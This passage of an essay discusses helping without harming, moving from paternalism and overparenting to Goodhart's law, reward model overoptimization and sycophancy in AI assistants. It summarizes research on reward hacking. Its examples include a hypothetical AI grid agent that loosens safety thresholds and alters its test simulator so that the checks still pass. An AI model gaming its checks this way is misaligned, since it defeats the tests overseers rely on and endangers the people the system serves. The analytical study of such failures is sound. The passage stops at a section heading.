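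Courts and hospitals more often deal with parents who refuse a particular treatment than with a choice between two homes. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, a study of court decisions, describes a German case in which deaf parents refused to let their youngest child have a cochlear implant, a device that can give a deaf person some hearing. With the implant, the child would have had to spend many hours away from home learning spoken language. The court weighed the effect on family life against the harm of not being able to hear, and let the refusal stand.

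If the court had followed the best interests standard literally, it would have asked only whether the child's life would go better with the implant. Even a slight advantage would have been enough to overrule the parents. Defenders of the standard usually interpret it less strictly. Loretta Kopelman, for example, takes it to mean choosing wisely among the alternatives, focusing on the child but also considering how family members' lives are connected. On that reading, judges could accept the parents' refusal, but "best" would be a misleading name for what the standard requires.

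Douglas Diekema, a paediatrician and bioethicist, made this complaint in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004) and proposed a harm threshold instead. According to *The harm threshold and Mill’s harm principle*, this threshold allows the state to intervene when parents put a child's vital interests at significant risk of serious harm. Vital interests are goods such as health, liberty and opportunity, which anyone would want whatever their plans in life. Diekema sets eight conditions for intervention. The first three listed in Physicians Insurance's *Ethical Conflict* are that the refusal creates a significant risk of serious harm, that the harm is imminent, and that the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it.

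These conditions don't clearly settle the implant case. Being unable to hear could limit a child's opportunities, but one who grows up signing in a deaf family has a language and a community. Unlike bleeding, the harm isn't imminent, though children learn to speak most easily when they are young. The result also depends on which harms the law recognizes. The German court could consider family life, whereas the Dutch threshold covers only the child's health, so a Dutch court might well have ordered the implant. In the same study, courts overrode parents in 12 of 14 cases where the refused treatment wasn't meant to save the child's life, and in both exceptions the court applied a harm threshold. That fits Diekema's claim that his threshold is more permissive, but 14 cases are too few to show that the threshold made the difference.

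Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, agrees with Diekema that courts don't and shouldn't demand the best, but he thinks the test should be whether the parents' decision is adequate, not whether it harms the child. Parents who move for work may make a child considerably worse off by taking them away from friends and school, but nobody should intervene if the child still has a good life overall. Conversely, parents who leave a child no worse off than before could still fail so badly to provide benefits they owe that intervention would be justified.

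Saunders would have the court ask directly whether growing up without the implant, in this family, is good enough. This avoids having to decide whether refusing the implant harms the child, which depends on the comparison. Refusal leaves the child no worse off than they are now, but perhaps worse off than they would have been with the implant. Saunders doesn't say where the threshold for "good enough" is, or whether it is the same for every child or depends on the best available option. A judge would therefore have little help in applying it, which is the trouble that Choate and Engstrom found with "good enough" in child protection. The choice of standard matters less when the stakes are higher. If a child would die without a blood transfusion, a court could normally order it under all three standards.

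As Birchley (2016) explains in *Harm is all you need?*, Diekema rejects best interests as the test for intervention but accepts it as the best guide for making decisions on a child's behalf. So a court that has good reason to overrule the parents should look for the treatment that is best for the child, not merely one that clears the threshold. Saunders likewise thinks best interests may serve as an ideal for parents. Many parents already seem to hold themselves to it. When Birchley, Gooberman-Hill, Deans and colleagues (2017) interviewed people involved in such decisions for *‘Best interests’ in paediatric intensive care*, parents said they considered only their child's welfare, while clinicians were more sympathetic to the interests of the whole family.

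The state has reasons to ask less of parents than they ask of themselves. Shields warns that if only children's interests mattered, a government could take children from adequate parents living in poverty and give them to richer ones. Ainsworth thinks the best interests standard already contributes to poor families losing their children, because it directs attention to parents' failings and away from their poverty. He notes that a third of the children in out-of-home care in New South Wales are Aboriginal. His evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the standard, since poor families also face closer surveillance and more of the hardships that lead to neglect. But a literal search for the best home would put them at a disadvantage. An English judgment that appears in Child Protection Resource's *Good Enough Parenting* says society must tolerate even "barely adequate" parenting. It accepts that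 some children will suffer disadvantage and harm as a result, because the state can't spare children all the consequences of their parents' faults.

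## How trying to do the most can leave a person worse off

Help can harm the person who receives it, so even a carer who could take on any burden might have reason to hold back. The cancer survivor whose partner kept taking the sweeping brush from him lost a little exercise and some hope of recovering. Help can also give someone more to do than they can manage, make them dissatisfied with a good result, or leave them few decisions of their own.

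### Help in place of practice

People learn to cope mostly by handling difficulties themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought our confidence in our abilities comes mainly from past successes. In *Helikopter Ebeveynlik ile Genel Öz-Yeterlik Arasındaki İlişkinin Sistematik Gözden Geçirilmesi ve Meta-Analizi*, Asıcı (2026) applies this to overparenting, also called helicopter parenting, which means more control, protection and involvement than suits a child's age. Some parents edit a university student's coursework or visit a professor to discuss their child's progress. The coursework may well improve, but the student misses a chance to succeed alone and may conclude that his parents don't think he could. Winnicott thought even babies needed small frustrations for a similar reason.

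Asıcı combined 13 studies with 4,473 participants, nearly all university students. Participants with more intrusive parents had a weak tendency to feel less confident that they could handle difficult situations. The correlation between overparenting and this confidence, called general self-efficacy, was −.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was stronger in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones.

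*Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies with 21,607 participants, most of them young adults. Overparenting correlated with depression (.20) and anxiety (.16), so differences in overparenting account, statistically, for about 4 percent of the differences in depression. Overparenting also correlated with slightly higher life satisfaction (.09), but that result came from the non-Western samples, where the correlation was .15. Hu and colleagues suggest that children may experience close involvement as warmth where families expect it. Only three studies measured subjective well-being, and they found no significant link.

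An earlier meta-analysis, *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, covered 52 articles and found correlations of .15 with depression and .14 with anxiety. These correlations were much the same whatever the age of the offspring, whereas Hu and colleagues found a stronger link with anxiety among adults (.175) than among adolescents (.113). If overparenting does harm by frustrating a wish for independence, it should do more harm as that wish grows with age, so the newer result fits the theory better.

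None of these correlations shows that overparenting caused the problems. In Hu and colleagues' review, 83 percent of the studies measured everything at one point in time, so they can't rule out that anxious children get more help because they are anxious. Anxious parents might also overparent and separately pass on a tendency to worry. The studies mostly relied on what the offspring said about their parents, and a depressed student may remember parents as more intrusive than they were. Self-efficacy is also a belief about competence, so a student could feel incapable while managing well.

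Following the same families over time avoids some of these problems because researchers can compare each adolescent with their own average. In *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being*, adolescents who reported more helicopter parenting than usual had no better or worse mood four weeks later. They felt slightly less free to make their own choices at the next measurement, and feeling less free predicted a slightly worse mood after that. The effects were tiny, but a few weeks is a short time to lose a skill or fail to learn one. It is still plausible that doing everything for a child leaves them less capable, but the evidence is thin and any average effect on mental health is probably small.

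### One more thing to do

Help often comes as advice, and advice usually gives the person who follows it more to do. Barry and Adelina (2025), in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, ran eight studies of what people recommend to someone who is anxious or depressed. They counted suggestions to start or do more of something, such as exercise, separately from suggestions to stop or do less of something, such as gambling. In most of the studies, participants read short descriptions of invented people and wrote what those people should do. Another study used real replies to Reddit users who had asked for advice.

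| Who gave the advice | Average suggestions to do more | Average suggestions to do less |
|---|---:|---:|
| 240 people reading invented cases | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| 204 people reading new cases | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| Reddit users | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 161 people prompted to suggest cuts | 3.29 | 2.69 |
| 176 people given the same prompts | 3.57 | 2.91 |

For the last two groups, Barry and Adelina explained the difference between the two kinds of advice, had participants practise both, and gave them five boxes for things to cut, followed by five for things to add. The gap narrowed a lot but didn't close.

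The title suggests that people overlook cutting back, but they also seem to think less of it. When 190 other participants rated ready-made advice on seven-point scales, they scored suggestions to do more 0.73 points higher for effectiveness and 0.59 points higher for feasibility than suggestions to do less. They may be right, since someone who never leaves the house probably does need to do more.

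People adapted their advice to the case, at least when prompted. If everything wrong in a person's life was something they were doing, such as gambling, participants suggested about as many cuts as additions. For strangers, suggestions to do more outnumbered suggestions to do less by an average of 0.62, but for a close friend there was no significant difference, and participants thought the cuts would benefit the friend more. This result bears most directly on carers, and it counts against assuming that people who know someone well will overload them with things to do. Still, these participants had boxes labelled for cuts in front of them, which a worried sister normally doesn't.

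Barry and Adelina also gave the cases to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that ChatGPT used at the time, and collected 800 replies. It recommended cutting back far less often than doing more, even for people whose problems all came from things they were doing. It also tended to suggest more additions than any of the human participants did.

Nobody in these studies had to follow the advice, and Barry and Adelina left it to future research to measure whether it helped or whether anyone felt overwhelmed. But sensible suggestions could add up to a bad plan. Suppose Ben's friends each recommend something different: stretches, a pain diary, a new diet, a breathing app. Each is worth 3 points to him. The effort of keeping up the first takes away 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4, because he has less time and patience left for each.

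| Measures Ben takes up | Total benefit | Total effort | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 21 | −3 |

Each friend has given him advice that would have been worth following on its own. But once he is following five pieces of advice, he is no better off than if he had followed none, and the sixth makes him worse off. His friends won't notice this unless someone asks what he is already doing.

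### Always looking for something better

People who want the best may also be less satisfied with what they get. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) used Simon's distinction between two ways of choosing to describe two kinds of people: maximizers, who look for the best option, and satisficers, who accept one that is good enough. Maximizers can't be sure they have the best option until they have checked every alternative, so when they stop searching and choose, they suspect that more searching would have found something better. Adding options makes this worse, because it raises people's standards and gives them more reason to blame themselves. Customers of a telephone monopoly can put up with poor service because they have no alternative, but once they can choose between companies, poor service starts to look like their own fault.

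Schwartz and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,747 people in seven groups, including students, commuters at a railway station, potential jurors and 752 health workers, most of them nurses. People who scored higher on their Maximization Scale tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with life, and reported more depression and regret. In further studies, maximizers were less satisfied with things they had bought and more upset when they saw someone else doing better. These findings are mostly correlations, and unhappy people may find it harder to be satisfied with a choice.

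Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the scale measures maximizing. Along with items about high standards and searching for alternatives, it has items about finding decisions difficult. In *On The Meaning And Measurement Of Maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) proposed defining maximizing as the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of searching through the alternatives. They treated difficulty and regret as causes or results of maximizing rather than parts of it.

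Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, tested whether "decision difficulty" was the same thing as indecisiveness. Among 336 people, scores on the two had a correlation of .85, about as high as one could expect from two questionnaires that measure the same thing. Wanting the best had almost no correlation with decision difficulty (−.01) and a slight negative correlation with indecisiveness (−.15). Since indecisive people tend to be less happy, a scale that includes indecisiveness will make maximizers look less happy than they are. Cheek and Goebel also note research in which maximizers got objectively better results.

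*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues, 2012) measured searching for alternatives and difficulty deciding on separate scales. It found that both were associated with unproductive decision habits, while a tendency to satisfice was associated with adapting well. *A New Look at the Impact of Maximizing on Unhappiness* found that maximizers had more regrets, which were associated with lower well-being, but also more hope of success, which was associated with higher well-being. High aims may therefore do little harm by themselves, and the harm seems more likely to come from endless comparison.

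All of these people were choosing for themselves, so the studies don't show how someone fares when a carer does the maximizing. One item on the original scale measures how hard people find it to shop for a gift for a friend, but not whether the friend likes the gift. Ben might be better off if Ana did the searching, and Schwartz and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes prefer to have others choose for them. But if she found him a good physiotherapist and then kept wondering aloud whether there was a better one, he would have a maximizer's doubts about a choice he hadn't made.

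### Leaving people their own choices

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism. He argued that an adult usually knows his own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who interferes, so interference is likely to go wrong. He also thought that judgement, like a muscle, gets stronger only with use. Both arguments would lose their force against a helper who really did know better and left room for practice. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best for him partly because it is his own, even if someone else could have designed one that was better in itself. That argument would apply even to such a helper.

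A carer can take over someone's life without ever overruling them. Suppose Ana, who cares for Ben, improves the dull supper he planned, finds him an excellent physiotherapist after he books an adequate one, and pays a bill he forgot. He is glad of each improvement, but after a few months of this, almost nothing in his week depends on what he decided.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, has considered how help could harm people if the helper were vastly more capable than they are. Human helpers leave some things up to the person because they can't foresee or control everything, but a superintelligent AI might leave nothing. He warns that its help might be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect the results, or that people might trust it so completely that they stop trying. The AI could pretend to be unreliable to keep people trying, but he rejects this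 because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

In his example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you the missing $250. You seem to have done nearly all of it yourself. But if you had been the sort of person to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 outright and leaves you to earn what you can. We can write the two policies like this:

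- Topping up: your total = whichever is larger, $1,000,000 or what you earn.
- A flat gift: your total = $1,000,000 + what you earn.

The second policy, the flat gift, is far more generous than the first, yet it leaves more of the result up to you, because every dollar you earn changes what you end up with. Under the first policy, earnings below a million make no difference.

Yudkowsky admits that it seems odd to care how a helper arrived at a decision when you get the same $250 either way. He wouldn't mind who cured cancer, but he cares how his own life comes to go well. One of his readers suggested a less puzzling version, that we care what the helper would have done if we had worked harder or less hard. This is about how much the result depends on us, and we can care about it without examining the AI's mind.

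He suggests that a very powerful benefactor should give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them to improve their own lives in it. He compares this to law, where courts follow precedent even when a fresh decision might be fairer, partly so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how a court will treat them. He concedes that real legal systems do badly at this, since nobody can know all the regulations. He offers the idea only as a minimum that any other way of helping should at least match.

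The proposal suits competent adults best. Better rules would do little for a toddler or someone with advanced dementia, who need a person to look after them. Predictable rules would also let some people ruin their lives when one small intervention could have saved them. Yudkowsky's remark about cancer implies that direct help is sometimes fine, but he doesn't say where it should stop. An AI that could foresee what everyone would do under each set of rules would, in a way, be choosing their lives when it chose the rules, but it would not then adjust the world to cancel out what each person did. Ana can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by fitting a handrail instead of walking behind Ben every time he climbs the stairs.

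### Would a competent maximizer make these mistakes?

Someone who believes in maximizing could agree with all of this and deny that it counts against their view. If moving in would make Ben less capable, it would do him less good than it appears to, and a competent maximizer would take that into account. Ben's friends went wrong because they kept adding measures after the third, when his net gain had stopped rising. A maximizer who knew the figures would have stopped at two or three. On this view, people over-help when they maximize help instead of welfare, and doing the best for someone cannot, by definition, leave them worse off than doing something else.

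This is logically correct. It also weakens a common argument for satisficing, because if less help would be better for Ben, a maximizer would recommend less help.

One reply is that some goods disappear when a carer tries to produce them. Ana can't give Ben the achievement of having recovered by his own efforts. She could secretly arrange an easy success for him, but then he would feel he had achieved something when he hadn't. She also can't decide each morning whether standing back is still worthwhile, because on any particular day it will seem better to remind him about one appointment, and if she always does, he never learns to remember them. She needs a settled policy of leaving appointments to him. A maximizer can accept this policy, as with the habits Pettit defended. On this view, Ana should change how she helps Ben, but she can still want the best for him.

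A more serious reply is that Ben's authority over his own life may not be just one more part of his welfare. Suppose he refuses to go to therapy, and Ana knows that if she tricked him into the car each week, he would recover enough to live alone and would make many more of his own decisions in later years. Most of us think she may argue and even plead with him, but that the decision is his. If his authority were simply a good to be promoted, like comfort or health, she ought to trick him, because he would end up with more of it. Giving it extra weight would only strengthen the case for the trick. His refusal instead limits what she may do to him, however well the trick would turn out.

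This reply holds even if the carer never makes a mistake about welfare. It has less force when the person can't make the decision, for instance if Ben is delirious. Some people would also allow a little trickery to prevent a disaster. The reply doesn't support satisficing, either. If Ben is happy to go to either of two clinics, his authority gives Ana no reason to choose the worse one. She can still look for the option that would do him the most good among those he is willing to accept.

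The remaining reply is that real carers misjudge what benefits other people, so it hardly matters what a perfectly informed carer would do. There are good reasons to expect such mistakes. Ana can see that Ben has eaten a proper meal tonight, but she can't see that he isn't learning to cook. When she suggests another exercise, he is the one who has to do it. The research on advice suggests that people think of things to add more readily than things to cut, though not for their close friends when prompted. The overparenting research is consistent with parents misjudging how much help is good for their children, but it doesn't show that they do.

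Carers also make the opposite mistake, when they miss pain that the other person hides or assume that someone who doesn't complain is fine. The risk of error is therefore a poor reason to always do less, and a better reason to ask the person, try one thing at a time and drop whatever doesn't help, as a sensible maximizer would anyway.

### What Ana's 100 must include

Moving in was worth 100 to Ben only on the assumption that Ana had judged correctly how it would turn out. That is a large assumption. The things she would think of first are probably his injury, his meals and his company in the evenings. Suppose those alone are how she arrived at 100, and that she left out the following:

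- 8 points for skills he would stop practising
- 7 for his frustration at having so little left to decide
- 5 for the effort of all the extra exercises and appointments she would find for him
- 5 for the doubts she would raise about whether he could be doing better

The correct score is then 75, which is less than the 80 his own arrangement was worth. Ana would take on a burden of 60 and leave him worse off than if she had stayed at home.

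If the 100 already allows for these losses, she shouldn't subtract them again, and moving in would be best for his welfare. The figure would have to cover more than the weeks when he is injured, because whether he can still run his own household a year after she leaves matters at least as much as how quickly he recovers.

The score should include his frustration at being managed, because it makes his life go worse. His right to turn her down is separate from the score, so she would not be entitled to move in against his wishes even if that scored 100. She could still offer to drive him to therapy, which scored 90, but that figure needs checking too, since without the lifts he might have learned to take the bus.

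## What happens when a measure of welfare is optimized

Ana's scores for Ben were guesses, so she might prefer to measure something. Suppose she asks him every evening to rate his pain from 0 to 10, and judges each change she tries by whether the number falls. For ordinary changes, such as a firmer chair or a different physiotherapist, a lower number probably means he is better off. But his lowest scores might come on days when he never gets out of bed, or takes so many painkillers that he sleeps until evening. If she keeps doing whatever lowers the number, she may end up encouraging both.

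The pain score is a decent proxy for Ben's welfare when Ana is comparing chairs. It fails for options with the most extreme scores because they are unlike the options that made it look reliable.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. His observation was later reworded as: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

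David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus some noise, and choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. Suppose the benefit Ben would get from the local physiotherapists averages 50 with a variance of 100, and their online ratings add random error with an average of 0 and a variance of 25. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, then:

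expected benefit = 50 + (rating − 50) × 100 ÷ (100 + 25)

Ana should expect a benefit of 74 from a physiotherapist rated 80. If she expects 80, she will usually be disappointed. Despite lucky errors of this kind, the highest-rated physiotherapist is still her best choice.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when a hard search finds options that raise the proxy in a different way, outside the range where the proxy and the true value were correlated. Ben's days in bed are an example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in AI training, where strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind its scoring system. Superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores of those outputs.

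The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal one, a system selects for something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial one, someone deliberately manipulates the measure.

### Three replies and a flawed score

An example from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, is small enough to work out in full. An AI system can give three replies to a question:

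| Reply | Chance of producing it | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In Gans's example, the true value is the probability that a reply is acceptable. If we treat it as the benefit to a user, purely for illustration, the example becomes a case of helping someone.

The proxy score is 60 percent true value and 40 percent an irrelevant feature. The third reply has the maximum amount of that feature, so it gets the highest score even though it is the least beneficial. Someone who tested the score on ordinary replies would hardly notice the problem, because the third reply turns up only once in fifty. Across random replies, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88.

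Now suppose the system draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The third reply wins if it appears at all, and the second wins only if every draw produces it. Otherwise the first wins. This gives:

expected true value = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Replies drawn | Chance of keeping the third | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
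|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few draws help because they nearly always include the first reply, so the user rarely has to settle for the second. By the fourth draw, there is little left to gain this way, and each further draw is another chance for the third reply to appear. From 19 draws onwards, the user would do better with a single reply chosen at random. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see no reason to stop.

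Gans uses the example to describe training, which makes high-scoring replies more probable instead of filtering replies afterwards. If training favours high scores strongly enough, the system gives the third reply almost every time and the true value falls towards 0.4.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The first careful measurements of this effect in language models came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores to train assistants, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Checking every stage of optimization with real people would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. The experiment had four steps:

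1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scored the results.

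The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score initially improves and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best place to stop is where the gold score peaks. With best-of-n, the peak is at α/(2β), half the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. With reinforcement learning, it is at about 37 percent of the distance at which that method's gain has disappeared.

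Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Lucky errors alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, as in the physiotherapist example, the two would rise together. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. Penalizing movement away from the original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance from that behaviour, though this result may have depended on the training settings.

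The gold model stands in for human judges, but even a perfect copy of people's choices wouldn't measure their welfare, because judges sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. The experiments measured the gap between a proxy and the judgments it imitates. Any gap between those judgments and what benefits people is additional.

True reward does not always rise and then fall as selection gets stricter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible patterns: true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall before it recovers. Someone who stops at the first sign of decline will therefore occasionally stop too soon.

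### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, based on the KL divergence from the system's original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this may not protect true value at all. They treat the proxy as the sum of true value and an error, and ask how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average but nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

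If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can raise its average score as much as it likes while hardly changing what it does. It behaves normally almost all the time, and very occasionally gives an answer that the proxy wildly overrates. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t was originally 1/t². The system could add about 20 points to its average score in either of these ways:

- It gives answers with errors above 1,000 in one case out of 100, up from one in a million. The KL divergence is about 0.08.
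- It gives answers with errors above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000, up from one in a trillion. The KL divergence is about 0.00015.

More extreme errors incur a smaller penalty for the same gain. Users don't benefit, because nearly all the answers are the ones they would have received anyway. This no longer works when the errors have a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, the first change would produce a divergence of about 10, because errors that large would have been almost impossible before.

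"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since true value can end up no higher than before optimization, not necessarily lower. The proof also shows only that such behaviour exists and scores well, and training might never find it. But a small divergence doesn't prove that the score reflects real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling. They then examined two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and when they searched for strange text that scored highly, they found only small gains, so these models probably weren't vulnerable to the trick. However, they doubted that the errors were independent of true value.

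### When the worst options have the largest errors

Later work drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi build on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguished weak cases, where over-optimizing a measure is useless, from strong ones, where it does harm. They add a benign case, in which the measure becomes less and less informative among the highest scorers but the true goal keeps rising. This happens when goal and error are both normally distributed, even if they are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

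In their strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. As the required score rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. In their formula, a tenfold increase in the required score eventually divides the expected value by 100 for one tail and by 10,000 for a lighter one. So we need to know whether huge errors go with bad options, as well as how often they occur.

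*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about questions with right and wrong answers. The result of heavy selection depends on whether right or wrong answers supply more of the very highest scores. Suppose there are equally many right and wrong answers, and the scores of each group are normally distributed. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

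| Answers scoring above | Share that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

Although these tails are very light and right answers score higher on average, almost all of the very top scorers are wrong. The same could happen to Ana if she chose treatments for Ben by their reviews. Sound treatments might get consistently good reviews, while quack treatments get a mix of terrible and ecstatic ones.

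The paper also derives a warning sign that uses only the scores, so a system can estimate when further sampling has become risky without knowing which answers are right. The warning sign works best when the scores of right and wrong answers form two distinct groups. The case where wrong answers score higher on average needs further study.

### When pushing harder stays safe

Optimizing a proxy for welfare is safe when the proxy's errors are small for every available option. If the score is never off by more than e, the highest-scoring option can be at most 2e worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the highest-scoring option by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. This limit holds however thorough the search is.

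The bound on the score's error has to be small. In Gans's example, no score is off by more than 0.28, but that only guarantees that the selected reply has a true value of at least 0.34, far below the 0.74 from a random reply. If every error were within 0.05, the guarantee would be 0.8 and heavy selection would be safe. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents their catastrophic case, because no answer can then earn a limitless score. A capped score can still be inaccurate, however.

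The bound also has to cover options that nobody has tried. Ana can try three chairs and two physiotherapists and check whether Ben's pain score matches how he is doing with each. She can then choose the best-scoring of these with some confidence, but her checks don't cover a new drug that makes him sleep all day. One way to reduce errors on unfamiliar answers is to average several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it. Another approach is to limit the search, as quantilizers do by choosing at random among the better options.

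Pushing harder can also stay safe if measurement improves at the same time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement this takes, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to:

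√(the smaller of log M and K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, at least in this simplified model, provide no information about the rest. The largest possible gain is therefore the difference between the best of those answers and an average one, which grows very slowly with the number of answers. Once K exceeds log M, the system moves further from its original behaviour than the data can guide it. By this formula, going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

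Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. As in 2022, the gold scores came from a model rather than from people; this one had 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest gold score reached along the way. Growth with √log M fitted these peaks very well, and far better than growth in proportion to M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies.

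A fixed proxy becomes riskier as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this much damage. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed goal does worse than one acting at random unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not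 between them, which is still much less than people can do.

The same paper includes a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law. Even a small amount of information about the true goal can produce a proxy that does some good, if the agent pursues it gently enough. The theorem doesn't establish how gently, so in practice someone still has to look at the results.

One can collect new judgments on what the system now does, retrain the proxy, and continue. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds, with fresh feedback in each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. This optimistically assumes that every round works as well as the first.

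Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a gold model in place of people. After one round, heavy optimization drove the gold score below zero, but by the fourth the score stayed positive even at large distances. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a little over-optimization always remained. Systems that restarted each round from their original behaviour did well, while those that carried on from an over-optimized version often never recovered.

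Ana can do something similar by asking Ben how he is getting on before each new change and going back to his old routine if things have gone wrong. But asking for the same pain score again won't help if that score is what misled her. The gold model experiments don't test this problem, because fresh feedback in them was correct by definition. If people prefer flattering answers to useful ones, a reward model trained on another 100,000 of their ratings will favor flattery more reliably.

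## AI assistants trained to please users or to improve their lives

People often prefer flattering answers, and AI assistants learn much of their behaviour from what people prefer. A developer who wants an assistant to benefit its users has the same problem as Ana with her pain score, but with hundreds of millions of users, and nobody can talk to each of them individually.

### What the training rewards

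According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The score used in reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Judgments of this kind usually concern a single reply. Someone comparing two replies to a woman who has quarrelled with her sister can judge which is clearer and which feels kinder, but cannot know whether the sisters are speaking a month later.

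OpenAI also tests new versions on a small number of users before a full release. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. This is a second round of optimization, because a version that does well is more likely to be released to everyone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that developers who charge by usage, or set targets for keeping customers, profit from continued conversation even when a person would be better off with less of it.

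### The GPT-4o update

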